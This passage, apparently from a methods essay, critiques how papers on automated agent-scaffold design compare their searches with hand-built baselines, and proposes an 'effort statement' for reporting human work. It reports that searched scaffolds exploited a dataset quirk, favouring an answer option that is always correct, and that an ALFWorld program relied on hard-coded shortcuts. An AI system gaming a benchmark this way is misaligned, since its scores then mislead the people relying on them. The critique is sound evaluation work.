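Held-out tasks don't always reveal this kind of overfitting. In 21 of LiveMath's 35 search questions, one option says that another is right but that a stronger result exists, and the option saying this is always correct. All three search methods learned to favour it. The same kind of option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is again always correct, so favouring it also works on the test set. With one small model, the finished scaffold answered all 53 of those questions correctly but only 22 of the other 71.

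On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program that looks for objects in likely places and never calls the language model. It passed 93.3% of the held-out games. ADIAS's score of 94.0% could come partly from similar rules, and a reader could look for them in the code Jiang and colleagues have published. SkillOpt failed every ALFWorld task in their comparison but gained 46.2 points on the search tasks here, so its failure on ALFWorld is probably due to the agent it started from.

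People can reasonably disagree about what counts as overfitting. A rule that tomatoes tend to be in the fridge is a shortcut if the aim is a general agent, but ordinary kitchen knowledge if the aim is a household robot. An engineer might put the same rule in a hand-built scaffold, so a comparison that removes such shortcuts from the automated side should also remove them from the hand-built side.

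The split also starts from $S$, not from a tuned baseline, so it can't detect engineering missing from $S$. An engineer who read a few failed runs could have written the message about ineffective edits in ten minutes. The seven tasks in the remainder may therefore reflect a real improvement in the scaffold without being evidence that a search designs better than a person.

### Generic prompts as the manual side

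Some papers compare automated design with techniques that nobody has adapted to the task. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) introduces OneFlow, a search that designs workflows a single agent can carry out cheaply, and concludes that automatically designed workflows substantially outperform manual baselines. Across its six main benchmarks, the best automated result does beat the best manual one, but "substantially" is a generous description of an average lead of 3.5 points. The lead ranges from 1.0 points on school mathematics to 8.1 on a set of short Python problems.

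The manual baselines are four generic methods: a direct question, a request to reason step by step, a combination of five such answers, and a prompt in which the model plays several experts. The paper describes no tuning for any of them. On the automated side, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through 20 rounds of design and could study failures on a fifth of each benchmark.

Two oddities in the manual results suggest that nobody checked them closely. First, combining five answers scores 37.7 on the MATH benchmark, while a single step-by-step answer scores 50.9. Voting normally helps on such problems, so a 13-point drop suggests a fault in how the code extracts or combines answers. The paper also runs every method at temperature 0, which leaves little variety among the answers being combined. Second, the step-by-step and several-experts prompts have identical average scores on five of the six benchmarks,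 which could be a copying error.

OneFlow's workflows cost less than the five-answer baseline on all six benchmarks and score higher on each, so more inference alone doesn't explain the lead. The right baseline would have been an engineer with the same validation questions and 20 tries at the prompt. Given what prompt tuning achieved for Kumar and colleagues, she could plausibly have closed most of a 3.5-point gap, though their tasks were different.

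### Comparing with the code that was already there

Researchers can also use existing code as the baseline instead of building one. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten research repositories, each with code that trains or modifies a model, and four hours to improve that code. The baseline is the repository's original code, run on the same hardware with the same time limit of up to twelve hours and the same hidden evaluation, so only the source code differs. The benchmark covers training algorithms, but the same rule would work for scaffolds.

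This shows only whether the agent's code produces a better model than the code that was already there. Chi and colleagues say they make no claim about human performance. In the notation used here, they measure $A - S$, which is the right quantity for a team deciding whether to let an agent modify its existing code. On their scale, where 0.1 is the repository's own algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect score, the average attempt reached 0.166, and 124 of 290 attempts did worse than the repository's algorithm.

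Chi and colleagues argue that their baseline can't have been tuned on a different evaluation, because it isn't a published number. That is true of the score, but the developers wrote the code for their own purposes and may have tuned it for those. In one task, an agent reduced a pruned language model's perplexity from 53.4 with the original code to 13.0. The improvement could come from a brilliant change by the agent, or from an original recipe that nobody had adjusted for this model and test. Only a comparison with a person given the same four hours could help distinguish these explanations.

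### An effort statement

None of these papers measures human hours. Their stricter methods control for inference, overfitting and computing conditions, but they can't show how much work a hand-built scaffold received or what more work would have achieved. Authors have to report that themselves, and eight fields are enough:

- people: how many worked on the scaffold, and their experience with programming, with agents and with this benchmark
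- person-hours, with the method of measurement and a range if the method is rough
- iterations and prompt revisions, with the development scores in order
- variants tried and variants dropped
- development data: which tasks the designers could see, and whether they saw transcripts or only scores
- inherited code and techniques, with the score of any inherited scaffold before changes
- assistant use: which model, how many runs and tokens, and who chose the changes
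- the same seven entries for the automated side, including human work on the seed scaffold, the search space and the meta-prompts

Here is the statement for ADIAS on return requests, filled in from the paper. A blank cell means the paper doesn't report that information.

| Field | Handcrafted agent | ADIAS search |
|---|---|---|
| People and experience | | |
| Person-hours and method | | |
| Iterations | | 10 |
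| Variants tried / dropped | | 11 / 10, counting the starting agent |
| Development data seen | | 55 training tasks with transcripts, 15 validation tasks with scores only |
| Inherited code and techniques | ReAct, a published design | Agent with one model call; public task information from one web search |
| Assistant use | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the revisions; 8.1 million tokens |

The search's column is fuller because a program records its rounds and tokens. Nobody published a record of the human work in either column, and perhaps nobody kept one. Someone designed the failure list, wrote the diagnosing agent's instructions and presumably tried versions of both that didn't work.

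### What the conference checklists ask

Machine learning conferences already make authors fill in checklists, but these mostly cover computation. On the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper gives the data splits and hyperparameters and explains how they chose them. Under its guidance on computing resources, they should also disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed experiments. This disclosure comes closest to a count of dropped variants, but an author can satisfy it with a single sentence about GPU time.

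The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) uses the Responsible NLP checklist to ask authors at its conferences for the total computing budget, the hyperparameter search and the best values found. It also asks whether a score is a maximum, an average or comes from a single run, and whether the authors used AI assistants.

Neither checklist includes a question about person-hours, prompt revisions, or whether the baseline was tuned as much as the proposed method. A team could answer every question honestly and still compare its search with an agent that somebody wrote in an afternoon. The smallest useful addition would be a separate question about how each baseline was tuned, since authors now tend to describe only the tuning of their own method.

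### Objections to reporting effort

A paper on automated design recommends a method for tasks that nobody has worked on yet. A reader who follows the recommendation has to repeat the search and its setup, and can judge whether that is worthwhile only if she knows what the same work would have achieved by hand. The final score is enough for someone choosing an existing scaffold to run, who can compare the best scores available within her budget and ignore how long each scaffold took to build.

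A more serious problem is that an hour of one person's work isn't equal to an hour of another's. The two people in *AppSci-Bench* ended up 17 points apart on average, and no formula can convert their hours into a common unit. Hours are still useful for rough comparisons, because skill alone can't explain a difference between 2 hours and 200. Papers that report GPU-hours name the chip because chips differ in speed. Describing the engineer's experience helps readers interpret engineering hours in the same way, though less precisely.

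Keeping records takes little time if the engineer starts on the first day. A complete statement for the invented bug-fixing agent could read: "One engineer with five years of Python experience, who had not built an agent before, spent 12 to 15 person-hours on the scaffold. Of these, 8.5 were logged and the rest were estimated from commits. The work included three iterations (18, 22, 21 and 27 of 40 tasks), four prompt revisions and four variants, one of which was dropped. The engineer saw all development tasks and transcripts, and used no inherited scaffold and no assistant." The log would need perhaps a dozen short entries. Reconstructing the same facts a year later could take days and would produce less reliable numbers.

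Authors can also exaggerate the hours they report for a baseline in the statement. Saved versions with their scores and dates are harder to fake, and they show whether the changes were serious attempts or 30 rewordings of one sentence. A better safeguard is to have someone with the opposite interest tune the baseline. For example, the scaffold's developers could be invited to tune it on the same development set before anyone sees the test results. Reviewers should ask for the statement but not set a minimum number of hours, because authors would then have a reason to report exactly that number.
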